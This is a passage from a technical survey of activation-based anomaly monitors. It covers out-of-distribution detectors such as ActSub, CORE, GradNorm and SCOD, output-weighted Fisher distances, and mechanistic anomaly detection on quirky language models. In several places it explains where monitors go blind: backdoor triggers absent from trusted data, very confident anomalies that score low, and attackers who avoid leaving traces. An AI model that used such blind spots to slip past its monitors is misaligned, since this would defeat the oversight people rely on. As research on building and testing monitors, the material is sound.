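To compare the parts directly, Zöngür and colleagues computed the cosine score from the decisive part, the insignificant part and the whole activation of the same ResNet-50. The far-OOD images included photographs of nature and textures, while the near-OOD images came from two collections closer to ImageNet. These are the AUROCs:

| Part of the activation | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
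|---|---|---|
| Decisive | 0.702 | 0.763 |
| Whole | 0.718 | 0.878 |
| Insignificant | 0.675 | 0.927 |

This is the most direct test of whether a monitor should discard directions with little effect on the output. On far-OOD images, discarding them lowered the AUROC from 0.878 to 0.763, while keeping only them raised it to 0.927. At a threshold that 95% of normal images pass, 60.5% of far-OOD images also passed when the score used the directions that affect the output most, compared with 29.3% when it used those with little effect.

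For near-OOD images, the whole activation did best, and the insignificant part did worst. ActSub's decisive score, which shapes only the decisive part, gives a stronger reason to discard insignificant directions for these images. Its near-OOD AUROC was 0.849, compared with 0.814 when SCALE, ActSub's default shaping method, was applied to the whole activation. Adding the insignificant score lowered the near-OOD AUROC slightly to 0.842 but raised the far-OOD AUROC from 0.936 to 0.970.

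Zöngür and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from training. A classifier learns to align activations with the directions of its known classes. It also does this to images from outside those classes, so they look normal along the directions that most affect the output. Moving along a direction that hardly affects the output barely changes the loss, so training does little to organise activations there. Zöngür and colleagues compare the result to a random network, whose features can still distinguish many kinds of input.

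This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The earlier layers use the same weights to produce both parts of the activation, so training for classification must also change the insignificant part.

The insignificant score was much less reliable on MobileNetV2, a smaller ImageNet classifier, than on ResNet-50. Its average AUROC over the same four foreign datasets was 0.762, compared with 0.899 for ResNet-50. It still detected textures well, with an AUROC of 0.964, but its AUROC on photographs of places was 0.648. Combining it with the decisive score raised the average AUROC only slightly, from 0.950 for the decisive score alone to 0.954.

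One possible reason is the size of the null space. MobileNetV2's penultimate activation has 1,280 coordinates, so only 280 directions are guaranteed to have no effect on the 1,000 logits, compared with 1,048 in ResNet-50. Zöngür and colleagues do not test this explanation.

On a vision transformer, an image classifier with a different design, the relative Mahalanobis distance of Ren and colleagues performed better than ActSub. Its AUROCs were 0.801 on near-OOD images and 0.926 on far-OOD images, compared with 0.785 and 0.916 for the better of the two ActSub versions.

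### Low variance and low effect are different properties

Kamoi and Kobayashi selected directions by how much activations vary along them, while Zöngür and colleagues selected them by how much they affect the output. A direction along which activations hardly vary can still affect the output, because the weights of the later layers determine its effect, whereas its variance comes from the data.

Suppose trusted activations have a standard deviation of only 0.1 along some direction, but each unit of movement along it changes the logit by 40. A shift of one standard deviation along this low-variance direction then changes the logit by 4.

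The softmax-invariant direction in ResNet-50, described earlier, is a real example of the reverse case, with high variance but little effect on the output. It aligns almost perfectly with the singular vector that has the smallest non-zero singular value, so ActSub classifies it as insignificant. But a detector that keeps only low-variance directions would discard much of it.

Zöngür and colleagues measured the cost by computing the cosine score with four definitions of the insignificant part:

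| Directions in the insignificant part | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Low-variance directions | 0.641 | 0.716 |
| Low-variance directions, with the softmax-invariant direction forced in | 0.657 | 0.906 |
| Null space of the weights | 0.664 | 0.922 |
| Directions with small or zero singular values | 0.675 | 0.927 |

Adding essentially one direction out of 2,048 raised the far-OOD AUROC by 0.19. The null space alone then did almost as well as ActSub's larger set of directions, so including directions with a small but non-zero effect on the output improved detection only slightly more.

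The poor result for low-variance directions may differ from Kamoi and Kobayashi's success with them because Kamoi and Kobayashi used the Mahalanobis distance, which, unlike cosine similarity, magnifies small deviations along those directions. The networks and foreign images were also different.

Not every good detector needs the softmax-invariant direction. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) scores an image by the gap between its highest logit and the average of the others. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves this gap unchanged. On the image model CLIP, the paper reports better detection with this score than with several that such a shift does change, including the energy score.

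### Residuals and combined scores

A later detector also found a strong signal outside the direction that determines the predicted class's logit. Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, remove from each activation the part that lies along the weight vector $w$ of the predicted class:

$$a_{\perp}=a-\frac{a^{\top}w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

They found that the residuals $a_{\perp}$ of training images in the same class tend to point in a similar direction. CORE measures how well a new residual aligns with the average direction for the class that the network predicts, then adds this to the energy score after putting both on a common scale. These are the average AUROCs over eight foreign datasets:

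| Classifier | Energy score | Residual score | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.820 | 0.843 | 0.867 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 0.793 | 0.823 | 0.843 |
| Swin transformer, ImageNet | 0.840 | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.803 | 0.753 | 0.821 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.772 | 0.763 | 0.808 |

The residual score beat the energy score on all three ImageNet models but lost on both CIFAR-100 models. Yang and colleagues attribute the losses to those networks' smaller activations, which they say make the residuals noisier. In every case, the combined score did better than either score alone.

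CORE's residual is perpendicular to the weight vector of only the predicted class, so the other logits can still depend on it. Yang and colleagues' description of the residual as the part that the classifier discards is therefore too strong. Suppose a two-class model has weight vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and an activation at $(3,0)$. The logits are 3 and 0, so the model predicts class 1. Adding $(0,5)$ changes only the residual, but the logits become 3 and 5, and the prediction switches to class 2. CORE is thus evidence that directions perpendicular to the predicted class's weight vector help detection, which is a weaker claim than the one ActSub tests.

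Combining scores does not always help. Kamoi and Kobayashi added ODIN, a detector based on softmax probabilities, to their Mahalanobis score. They tuned the combination on images of house numbers and tested it on another foreign dataset, TinyImageNet. The AUROC rose from 0.741 to 0.863 on one CIFAR-100 classifier but fell from 0.851 to 0.700 on another.

### Does distance answer the right question?

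*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that better scores cannot fix a basic mismatch between what detectors test and what users want to know. A detector based on activation distance tests whether an input's features are far from those seen in training, while the user wants to know whether the input comes from a different distribution. The answers can differ because a classifier only needs to learn features that separate its own classes.

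For example, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to distinguish cats from dogs, and their activations overlapped heavily. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

Insignificant directions can therefore reveal an unfamiliar image only if the network happens to represent what is unusual about it. ActSub's insignificant score did much worse on near-OOD than on far-OOD images, as we would expect if networks often fail to represent the finer differences.

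Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled normal and foreign activations from ImageNet models to estimate how often the information is missing. Even with the foreign examples, which a real monitor would not have, the classifier could not cleanly separate the two groups on the harder datasets. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any feature-based detector, but they tested only a linear classifier, and a non-linear detector might do better.

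Nobody knows in advance which directions will be useful. Li and colleagues computed principal components from normal and foreign activations combined, then kept the number of components that gave the Mahalanobis distance its best AUROC. Discarding the other components improved detection by more than 10 percentage points on average. But components chosen for one foreign dataset made detection worse on others.

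Li and colleagues call a direction irrelevant if it doesn't help tell two particular datasets apart. Such a direction can still determine the model's output, and a direction that is ideal for detection may have no effect on the output. Their results therefore don't support deleting directions that don't affect the output. They do suggest that no fixed set of directions, including ActSub's, will be best for every kind of novelty.

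Li and colleagues are also sceptical of combined scores. In their tests, neither a simple sum of two scores nor *ViM* (2022), which converts the length of an activation's low-variance part into an extra logit and compares it with the ordinary ones, consistently beat simpler methods. These results are a reason to be cautious about methods that report large average gains, although ViM selects directions by variance and Li and colleagues did not test ActSub.

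### Novelty and consequence

A direction that detects novelty perfectly may still not indicate whether the novelty affects the model's accuracy. Suppose a hospital buys a new scanner whose images shift activations by 5 standard deviations along a direction that has no effect on a classifier's logits. A monitor that checks this direction could give the same scores whether the classifier is right on 95% of the new images or, because of other changes in them, on only 40%.

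The OOD experiments cannot distinguish these cases because the model mislabels every foreign image in them. To test whether insignificant directions help detect errors, researchers would need a set of altered images from familiar classes, with some images that the model still labels correctly and some that it does not. They could then measure whether the score is higher for the mislabeled images.

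Such a test might well give a disappointing result, because good training makes a model's output insensitive to harmless variation. Li and colleagues note that designers want classifiers to handle noisy images or images from a different hospital, not just flag them. If a classifier handles such changes by recording them along directions that hardly affect its output, a monitor on those directions will flag changes that the model already handles well.

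Zöngür and colleagues address part of this problem. When tuning the decisive score, they included drawings and other stylised versions of ImageNet objects among the normal images, so that the score would respond more to new kinds of object than to new styles. They do not describe doing this for the insignificant score, or report how often either score flags a stylised image that the model labels correctly.

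Adversarial attacks provide some evidence that directions with little information about the class can also reveal changes that affect the output. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested their distance on attacks designed to fool a CIFAR-10 classifier. For one strong attack, the AUROC was 0.958 with all the components and 0.953 without the first nine, so the attack left traces along directions that are nearly useless for classification. But they used examples of the attack to combine scores from different layers. An attacker who knew about the monitor might also be able to avoid leaving such traces.

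Mechanistic anomaly detection gives a stronger reason to keep directions that do not affect the output. If two penultimate-layer activations produce the same logits, they can differ only in the null space of the last layer. Any monitor that ignores the null space therefore gives them the same score, even if the model produced one answer by its normal process and the other by an unusual one, as in ARC's diamond example.

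When a quirky model gives the same answer for Alice and Bob, the only sign that it is using Bob's rule may lie along directions that do not affect the answer. A monitor may therefore need to keep these directions to detect Bob's rule. But activations could also shift along them when a prompt mentions Carol instead of Alice, which changes neither the answer nor the rule, so keeping them could cause false alarms.

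## How can a distance be weighted by its effect on the output?

A monitor can score a change in activation by its effect on the output probabilities instead of by its length. A simple formula gives this score for small changes, and it has proved accurate on language models. It gives a score of zero to changes with no effect on the output. But ordinary inputs also produce very different outputs, so a high score does not by itself mean anything is wrong.

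### From activations to probabilities

Suppose an activation moves by a small amount $d$. The logits then change by about $\delta=Jd$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the remaining layers. The softmax function multiplies each old probability $p_i$ by $e^{\delta_i}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The KL divergence between the old and new probabilities is therefore

$$D=\log\sum_i p_i e^{\delta_i}-\sum_i p_i\delta_i$$

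For small logit changes, this is about half their variance, with each change weighted by its probability:

$$D\approx\frac12\left[\sum_i p_i\delta_i^2-\Big(\sum_i p_i\delta_i\Big)^2\right]=\frac12\,d^{\top}J^{\top}FJ\,d$$

Here $F=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}$ is the Fisher information matrix of the softmax function. The $\mathrm{diag}(p)$ term weights each logit's change by the probability of its label or token. Subtracting $pp^{\top}$ removes any change that all the logits share, so a move of any length along ResNet-50's softmax-invariant direction scores zero.

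The formula has the same form as a squared Mahalanobis distance, with $J^{\top}FJ$ in place of $\Sigma^{-1}$, so its weights come from the model instead of the trusted data.

Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, checked the formula on 11 language models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. He made small changes to activations a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each model, and compared the measured divergence with the predicted one. Over 99 tests, the ratio between the two had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

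Picozzi also gives a theoretical reason to prefer this measure to Euclidean distance. If we stretched a model's activations along some direction and adjusted the next layer to compensate, the model would behave exactly as before, but the Euclidean distances would change. This argument does not apply to the Mahalanobis distance, because the trusted covariance would stretch with the activations and keep the distance the same.

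Further evidence comes from activation steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for the vector that makes a model prefer, say, "runs" to "run" while disturbing its other predictions as little as possible. For the same change in the target words, vectors chosen with the Euclidean distance disturbed the other predictions more than vectors chosen with the weighted distance, by a median factor of 1.30 on GPT-2, 1.79 on Llama-3-8B and 2.45 on Qwen3-8B. So the weights carry useful information about a model's sensitivity, although the experiment did not test detection.

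### Computing the score

Even for a small model such as Qwen2-0.5B, the Jacobian for the next token has about 136 million entries, and it differs for every input. But computing the score requires only the product $Jd$, which has one entry per logit. Forward-mode automatic differentiation computes this product in a single pass through the remaining layers. A cruder method is to run those layers on $h+\varepsilon d$ for a tiny $\varepsilon$, subtract the original logits from the result and divide by $\varepsilon$. The score is half the variance of the entries of $Jd$ under $p$.

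A monitor already has its $d$, for instance the difference between the new activation and the trusted mean. Wang and colleagues had the harder problem of solving for $d$, and their approximation takes a few hundred partial passes per case on the 8-billion-parameter models.

We can also compute the score with gradients. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) shows that $J^{\top}FJ$ is an average over possible outputs. For each output $y$, take the gradient $g_y$ of its log-probability with respect to the activation. The score is then

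$$\frac12\sum_y p(y)\,(g_y^{\top}d)^2$$

If the vocabulary is large, we can sample outputs from the model instead of summing over all of them. But a sample will usually omit the rarest outputs, which may be the ones a safety monitor should catch. Once we have the gradients at an activation, we can score any number of moves from it with little computation.

### The two-dimensional example again

In the earlier example, the logit for "yes" relative to "no" was $4a_1-2$, and the probability of "yes" at the trusted mean was 0.12. The Jacobian there is $(4,0)$. With only two possible answers, $F$ reduces to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.105, so the score of a move $d=(d_1,d_2)$ is

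$$\frac12\times 4^2\times 0.105\times d_1^2=0.84\,d_1^2$$

The irrelevant move, $(0,5)$, scores 0, and the move that reverses the answer, $(1,0)$, scores 0.84. Weighting therefore ranks the two moves correctly, whereas their Euclidean lengths, 5 and 1, rank them in the wrong order.

A monitor still needs a threshold. If trusted activations have a standard deviation of 1 along $a_1$, a threshold of about 3.23 flags 5% of them. The move $(1,0)$ scores 0.84, well below the threshold, and about 32% of trusted activations score higher. Weighting removes the alarm on $(0,5)$ but does not add one on $(1,0)$, because it magnifies ordinary variation along $a_1$ as much as the change we want to catch.

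Weighting helps much more when the change is unusual but other directions hide it. In the earlier example with 4,096 directions, the Mahalanobis distance usually missed a shift of 5 standard deviations along the one output-relevant direction. The weighted score leaves out the other directions, so it would almost always catch this shift.

### When the change is large

The exact divergence for the move $(1,0)$ is 1.52, so the score of 0.84 is only slightly more than half of it. The approximation uses the sensitivity at the starting point, where $p(1-p)$ is 0.105, but $p(1-p)$ rises to 0.25 halfway along the move, where the two answers are equally likely.

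The error can be much larger for an unlikely output. Suppose a token's logit rises by 10 while the others stay the same, which raises its probability from 0.001 to 0.96. The approximate score is 0.05, but the exact divergence is 3.13. A backdoor could cause this kind of change, since its trigger makes the model produce something it otherwise almost never would.

We can correct this part of the error without extra computation by putting the logit changes $Jd$ into the exact expression for $D$ instead of computing their variance. This gives 1.52 for the move $(1,0)$ and 3.13 for the rare token, provided the logit changes are right.

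They may not be right, because the remaining layers are not linear. In the earlier example with the logit $4\max(0,a_2-3)-2$, the derivative at the trusted mean misses the entire effect of the move $(0,5)$. Averaging the derivative along the path fixes this. At $a_2=0.5$, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, the derivatives are 0, 0, 0, 4 and 4, which average 1.6. Multiplying by the length of the move gives 8, the true change. Five points happen to be enough here, but a real network may need more.

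The plateaus in GPT-2 are a reason to expect this problem in practice, because derivatives measured on a plateau understate the effect of a move that leaves it. Wang and colleagues split large changes into several steps and recompute the weights after each one. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* also proves that the total weighted length of a path limits how far apart the output distributions at its two ends can be. A path with little sensitivity anywhere along it therefore cannot end in a very different output, but a path with low sensitivity only at the start can.

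The simplest remedy is to replace the activation, rerun the remaining layers, and compare the outputs. This takes one partial pass and involves no approximation. A real trusted activation is probably a better replacement than the trusted mean, because the mean is artificial and GPT-2 responds differently around artificial activations than around real ones. Measuring the separate effect of each of 4,096 coordinates this way would take 4,096 partial passes. Attribution patching instead uses gradients to estimate all of these effects at once.

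### Which output counts?

The formula so far measures the effect on the next token, which may not be the output that matters. Suppose a model starts every reply with "I", then recommends either approving or rejecting a loan. A change in activation could raise the probability of "approve" from 0.1 to 0.9 without affecting the first token. The next-token score would be 0, while the divergence between the distributions of whole replies would be 1.76.

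The divergence can also be large when the answer stays the same. If the probabilities of "Yes" and "yes" change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9, the next-token divergence is again 1.76. We can avoid this by adding up the probabilities of equivalent tokens before computing the divergence. Combining outcomes can reduce the divergence but never increase it. When Picozzi combined tokens by the first byte of the text they produce, the divergence fell for every pair he compared.

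For longer outputs, *Riemannian metrics for neural networks II* (2013) distinguishes between a measure that compares the probabilities of all the sequences a model could produce and one that adds up the divergence at each step of a single sequence. The second takes less computation because it needs only one text, but it leaves out any answer that differs from that text. If a change makes the model write "approve" instead of "reject", a monitor has to include the step at which the two answers start to differ.

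If the model acts as an agent, the relevant output may be an action several steps later, such as deleting a file. One wrong character in a file name can then matter more than a completely reworded explanation. A builder could group outputs by the action they lead to and compare the probabilities of the groups, but estimating those probabilities would usually require running the agent many times. Gradients cannot pass through an external program that the agent calls unless that program is differentiable.

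### Where should we measure sensitivity?

The Jacobian and the probabilities both depend on the input, so the builder has to decide where to compute them. One option is to measure sensitivity at the trusted mean or average it over the trusted set. Another is to measure it at each new activation. The results can be completely different:

| Logit for "yes" | Move from the trusted mean | Score with sensitivity at the mean | Score with sensitivity at the new activation | Exact divergence |
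|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4a_1-2$ | $(1,0)$ | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.52 |
| $4a_1-2$ | $(4,0)$ | 13.4 | 0.0001 | 12.0 |
| $4\max(0,a_2-3)-2$ | $(0,5)$ | 0 | 0.49 | 4.92 |

In the second row, the model ends up almost certain of "yes". Small changes to the new activation now hardly alter its probabilities, so the sensitivity there is close to zero even though the answer has reversed. A monitor that measures sensitivity only at the new activation could miss any anomaly that makes the model very confident.

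The third row shows the danger of fitting the weights to trusted data. If $a_2$ has a standard normal distribution on trusted inputs, only about one input in 740 has a value above 3, where the direction begins to affect the output. A trusted set of 500 questions may contain no such input, so even averaging over the whole set could give $a_2$ a weight of zero. A backdoor is an extreme case because its trigger is meant to be absent from the trusted data.

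Averaging is not always harmful. Picozzi averaged the weights over a set of reference prompts when designing changes to a model. The resulting changes carried over to new prompts and disturbed the reference behaviour less than changes designed with Euclidean distance. But he wanted to preserve behaviour on familiar prompts, so directions that mattered only on other prompts were not a problem.

Measuring at each new input also makes scores harder to compare. For a yes-or-no answer, $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the probability is 0.5 and 0.0099 when it is 0.99, so the same logit change would score about 25 times higher on the uncertain answer. The monitor would then partly measure confidence. Using the change in the logits themselves, without $F$, would avoid this, but it would also count changes that make no difference to the probabilities.

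### Weighting, projecting or adding a second score

A pure weighted distance gives no weight to the null space, where the image-classifier experiments found some of the best evidence of unfamiliar inputs. One compromise is to add a multiple of the squared Mahalanobis distance:

$$S=\frac12\,d^{\top}J^{\top}FJ\,d+\alpha\,d^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}d$$

In the two-dimensional example with both variances at 1, $\alpha=0.01$ gives a score of 0.85 to the consequential move $(1,0)$ and 0.25 to the irrelevant move $(0,5)$. With $\alpha=0.1$, the scores are 0.94 and 2.5, so the irrelevant move ranks higher. The right value of $\alpha$ depends on what the monitor is for, so it cannot be determined from trusted data.

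Another approach is to keep only the directions with a large effect on the output and compute the Mahalanobis distance within them. Sensitivity then decides which directions to include but not how much each one counts. If it also set the weights, one extremely sensitive direction could dominate the score even if it varied just as much on trusted inputs. However, there may be no natural cutoff. Picozzi ranked last-layer directions by their effect on the output in language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Between ranks 2 and 80, the squared effect was roughly proportional to one over the rank. If it followed that rule exactly, stopping at rank 10 would discard about half of the total squared effect within that range.

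When the output is a single yes-or-no answer, the Jacobian has only one row, so projecting leaves one direction for each input. The monitor would then test little more than whether the answer is unusual, which we could check without using activations.

The builder can also keep the output-weighted score and the plain distance separate and raise an alarm if either is too high. Allowing each a false alarm rate of 2.5% keeps the combined rate at or below 5%. This reduces detection very little in the example with 4,096 directions, where the output-weighted score would still catch the shift of 5 standard deviations over 99% of the time. The plain distance could still be used to detect changes that do not affect the output.

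Separate scores for distance and effect also help people interpret an alarm. An operator who only cares about wrong answers could give low priority to alarms with a large distance but almost no effect on the output, while an operator looking for unusual processes could not. Keeping two scores seems safer than weighting or projecting when the builder does not know what kind of anomaly to expect.

### GradNorm

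None of the work cited so far in this section tests the weighted distance as a monitor. The closest published tests are of image detectors that use gradients, mostly with respect to the network's weights instead of its activations. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) presents GradNorm, the best known of these detectors.

GradNorm takes the KL divergence between the network's predicted probabilities and a uniform distribution, in which every label is equally likely. It computes the gradient of this divergence with respect to the last layer's weights, then adds up the absolute values to get a score. A low score is a sign of an unfamiliar image, because networks tend to be less confident about such images.

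Huang and colleagues tested it on a ResNet trained on ImageNet, with four collections of foreign images. They also showed that the score is exactly the product of two simpler quantities, up to a constant:

$$U=\sum_i|a_i|,\qquad V=\sum_j|1-Cp_j|$$

where $a$ is the penultimate activation and $C$ is the number of labels. $U$ measures the size of the activation, and $V$ measures how far the probabilities are from uniform. The averages over the four collections were:

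| Detector | FPR at 95% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 81.7% | 0.620 |
| Energy score | 71.0% | 0.827 |
| $U$ alone | 71.0% | 0.747 |
| $V$ alone | 73.2% | 0.817 |
| GradNorm ($U\times V$) | 54.7% | 0.863 |

GradNorm was clearly the best of these, but the factorisation shows that it does not measure the effect of a particular change in activation. Two activations with the same total size and the same probabilities get the same score, even if one is far from the trusted data.

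The large lead over the Mahalanobis distance may also overstate the advantage. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) notes that the Mahalanobis distance was originally unreliable on ImageNet and that later work largely fixed this by normalising the activations. *MahaVar* (2026) describes one such method, Mahalanobis++, which rescales each activation to length one before computing the distance.

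Whether familiar inputs have larger or smaller gradients than unfamiliar ones depends on the choice of loss, so a large gradient is not a general sign of either normality or danger. Huang and colleagues found that familiar images had larger gradients than unfamiliar ones when the loss compared the output with a uniform distribution, but smaller gradients when it used the predicted label as the target. *Gradient Short-Circuit* (2025) cites other work in which gradients tend to be larger and more erratic on unfamiliar inputs.

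### Are the gradients necessary?

Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) argue in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* that gradients are not useful for detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. They compared GradNorm and other gradient-based scores with scores that use only the activation's size and the output probabilities.

On six pairings of small image datasets, the best gradient-based score had an average AUROC of 0.926, while $V$ alone reached 0.935. On ImageNet, multiplying the activation's size by the energy score gave an AUROC of 0.879, compared with 0.864 for GradNorm, and was better on all four foreign collections. A different measure of the activation's size raised the AUROC to 0.917, but the paper acknowledges that this comparison is not quite fair, because the measure was chosen using the test data.

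One of their scores is directly related to the weighted distance because it uses $\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)$, the sum of the diagonal entries of $F$. This sum measures how sensitive the probabilities are to the logits overall, and a high value suggests an unfamiliar image. It had an average AUROC of 0.933 on the small datasets but only 0.799 on ImageNet. Part of the weighted distance is therefore a reasonable detector even without any distance in it, so a fair test would need to show that the weighted distance does better than confidence alone.

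Igoe and colleagues make a strong case that GradNorm's success does not come from gradients as such. Their argument is weaker evidence against weighting activations in earlier layers by their effect on the output. At the last layer, the gradient is a simple combination of the activation and the probabilities, so we can always use those directly instead of computing it. There is no such shortcut for an activation with, say, twenty layers after it, because the Jacobian of those layers contains information about how they process the activation. Igoe and colleagues also leave open whether gradients contain useful information that existing methods do not exploit.

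### Sensitivity to the weights

SCOD (Sketching Curvature for OoD Detection) uses the same matrix $F$ but measures how the output would respond to a change in the network's weights. *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Sharma, Azizan and Pavone, 2021) starts from the idea that training data tightly constrain some combinations of weights and leave others almost free. If the prediction on a new input depends on the free combinations, the training data give little reason to trust it.

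SCOD first computes how sensitive the output is to each weight on the training inputs, and finds the main directions of sensitivity in the space of weights. For a new input, it measures the total sensitivity and subtracts the part that lies along those directions. Suppose a network has two weights and the training inputs are sensitive only to the first. A new input with sensitivities 5 and 0 gets a score of $25-25=0$. One with sensitivities 3 and 4 has the same total but gets a score of $25-9=16$. (The full method subtracts slightly less along directions that the training data fix less firmly.)

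This avoids one problem with weights fitted to trusted data, which ignore directions that have no effect on trusted inputs. If a new input depends on such a direction, its SCOD score rises. But SCOD still requires the model's output on the new input to be sensitive at the point where it measures, so a very confident wrong answer could get a low score.

For classifiers, Sharma and colleagues compared SCOD with the entropy of the output probabilities, a standard measure of how uncertain a prediction is. These are the AUROCs for detecting foreign images:

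| Training data | SCOD, all layers | SCOD, last layers | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 0s and 1s | 0.983 | 0.985 | 0.972 |
| Handwritten digits 0 to 4 | 0.963 | 0.964 | 0.958 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.908 | 0.932 | 0.922 |

SCOD's gains over entropy are small. On CIFAR-10, it did worse than entropy when it used all the layers. When it used only the last layers, it still had a lower area under the precision-recall curve, another common metric (0.905 compared with 0.917). It also took 57 milliseconds per image, compared with 11 for entropy.

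SCOD was more useful for networks that predict a number and give no indication of their confidence. One such network estimates an aircraft's position on a runway from a camera on its wing. Sharma and colleagues trained it on images from clear mornings, and SCOD distinguished those from images taken in cloudy weather or later in the day with an AUROC of 0.995. In another test, on clear mornings and afternoons, they counted an image as an anomaly if the network made a large error on it. SCOD separated large errors from small ones almost perfectly and did better than the other methods that work on an already trained network. This is better evidence that a monitor can detect wrong outputs than any test on foreign images, although it covers only one network and one fairly mild change.

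Memory is an obstacle for language models because storing 30 directions in the space of 8 billion weights would take 240 billion numbers. *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score* (2024) compresses the directions as it computes them, and it beat earlier methods when all had the same small amount of memory.

### Which detector works depends on the network

In the more recent comparison, which covers several kinds of image classifier and four training datasets, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that the best type of detector varied with how the network arranges its activations. Scores based on class averages or decision boundaries did better when each class formed a tight cluster aligned with the last layer's weights. Gradient-based scores were more competitive when the clusters were looser.

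They also tested how well detectors identify the classifier's mistakes on familiar kinds of image, and simple scores based on the output probabilities did best on both main network designs. A builder who only wants to catch wrong answers should therefore try the model's confidence first, and add a weighted distance only if it catches errors that confidence misses.

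## Do attribution features improve mechanistic anomaly detection?

Attribution features, which estimate how much each part of a model affects its answer, have not consistently improved mechanistic anomaly detection. In experiments on quirky language models, they did much better than activations on a few tasks and worse on others, and an operator with only trusted data could not have predicted which result to expect on a given task. The experiments also show that a monitor can detect an unusual process even when the answer is the same, so there is reason not to weight activations only by their effect on the final answer.

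### From activations to estimated effects

Each layer of a language model contains several attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B both have 32 layers with 32 heads each. We can measure a head's effect on the answer exactly by replacing its output, rerunning the later layers and seeing how the answer changes. This method, called activation patching, takes 1,024 runs per question to cover every head.

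Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced a faster approximation. It computes the gradient of the answer with respect to every activation at once, then multiplies each gradient by the proposed change:

$$\Delta_i\approx(a_i'-a_i)\cdot\nabla_{a_i}M$$

Here $a_i$ is the output of head $i$, $a_i'$ is its replacement, and $M$ is the number that represents the answer. For a 100-token prompt on the largest GPT-2, Nanda estimates this is about 30,000 times faster than patching every head at every token.

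Johnston and colleagues believe they were the first to use such estimates for anomaly detection. They let $M$ be the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits, and their main version replaces a head's output with its mean. Suppose a head's output is $(3,2)$, its mean is $(1,2)$ and the gradient is $(1.5,4)$. Replacing the output with the mean moves it by $(-2,0)$, so the estimated change in the logit difference is −3. The logit difference is more sensitive to the second coordinate, but that coordinate contributes nothing to the estimate because it is already at its mean.

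The detector collects the 32 effects from a layer into a vector and computes its Mahalanobis distance or local outlier factor relative to the effects on trusted questions. A large effect is therefore not suspicious in itself. If this head's effect is usually about −3 on trusted questions, −3 is normal and 0 may be an anomaly.

The short vector should also reduce dilution. The Mahalanobis distance would catch a shift of 5 standard deviations about 80% of the time with 32 independent directions, compared with 9% with 4,096. But this helps only if the unusual process shifts the effects that much.

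### Probe shift

A second type of feature, probe shift, uses a linear probe trained on trusted questions to predict the model's answers from an intermediate layer. The feature estimates how changes to earlier layers would affect the probe's output.

Johnston and colleagues describe the feature as an estimate of how much a change would reduce the probe's accuracy. In an earlier post, EleutherAI instead describes it as the difference between a change's effect on the model's output and its effect on the probe's output. Under EleutherAI's description, if replacing a head's output would lower the model's logit difference by 3 and the probe's by 0.5, the two effects differ by 2.5.

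This might work partly because the probe learns how the model represents its answer when following the normal rule. If the model reaches its answer another way, a change that affects the answer may no longer affect the probe's output as it usually does.

### Average results

These are the average AUROCs that Johnston and colleagues report for telling Bob-like from Alice-like questions:

| Features | Mistral, Mahalanobis | Mistral, local outlier factor | Llama, Mahalanobis | Llama, local outlier factor |
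|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.816 | 0.846 | 0.741 | 0.762 |
| Attribution | 0.827 | 0.850 | 0.639 | 0.730 |
| Probe shift | 0.846 | 0.852 | 0.652 | 0.737 |

Attribution and probe shift seem slightly better than activations on Mistral and worse on Llama. However, the Mistral averages for attribution and probe shift include squaring, an easy dataset on which they scored at least 0.94, and the averages for activations do not.

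Without squaring, the Mahalanobis averages are 0.814 for attribution, 0.833 for probe shift and 0.816 for activations. The local outlier factor gives 0.837, 0.838 and 0.846, respectively. Only probe shift with the Mahalanobis distance still scores higher than activations.

Even that lead depends on which activation result we use. EleutherAI's earlier post reports an average of 0.871 for the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations, with scores combined across all layers. On the same nine datasets, the post's results average 0.835 for probe shift and 0.790 for attribution. Johnston and colleagues do not explain why their activation figure, 0.816, is lower. They also give no combined scores for this detector on individual datasets, so the figure is difficult to check. Activations may therefore have been the best features for Mistral too.

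The Llama averages have a different problem, which is that they include three datasets on which the model never learned to switch rules. On the other seven, the local outlier factor gives nearly equal averages of 0.843 for activations, 0.829 for attribution and 0.848 for probe shift. With the Mahalanobis distance, attribution is still far behind, at 0.703 compared with 0.857.

Activations still did better overall when detectors had access to the unlabelled test questions. With the quantum entropy score, EleutherAI reports an average of 0.936 for Mistral's activations, 0.864 for the best version of probe shift and 0.840 for the best version of attribution.

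EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* concludes that none of the attribution methods consistently beat detectors that use only activations. After the Llama experiments, EleutherAI made this line of research a lower priority.

### Where attribution helped

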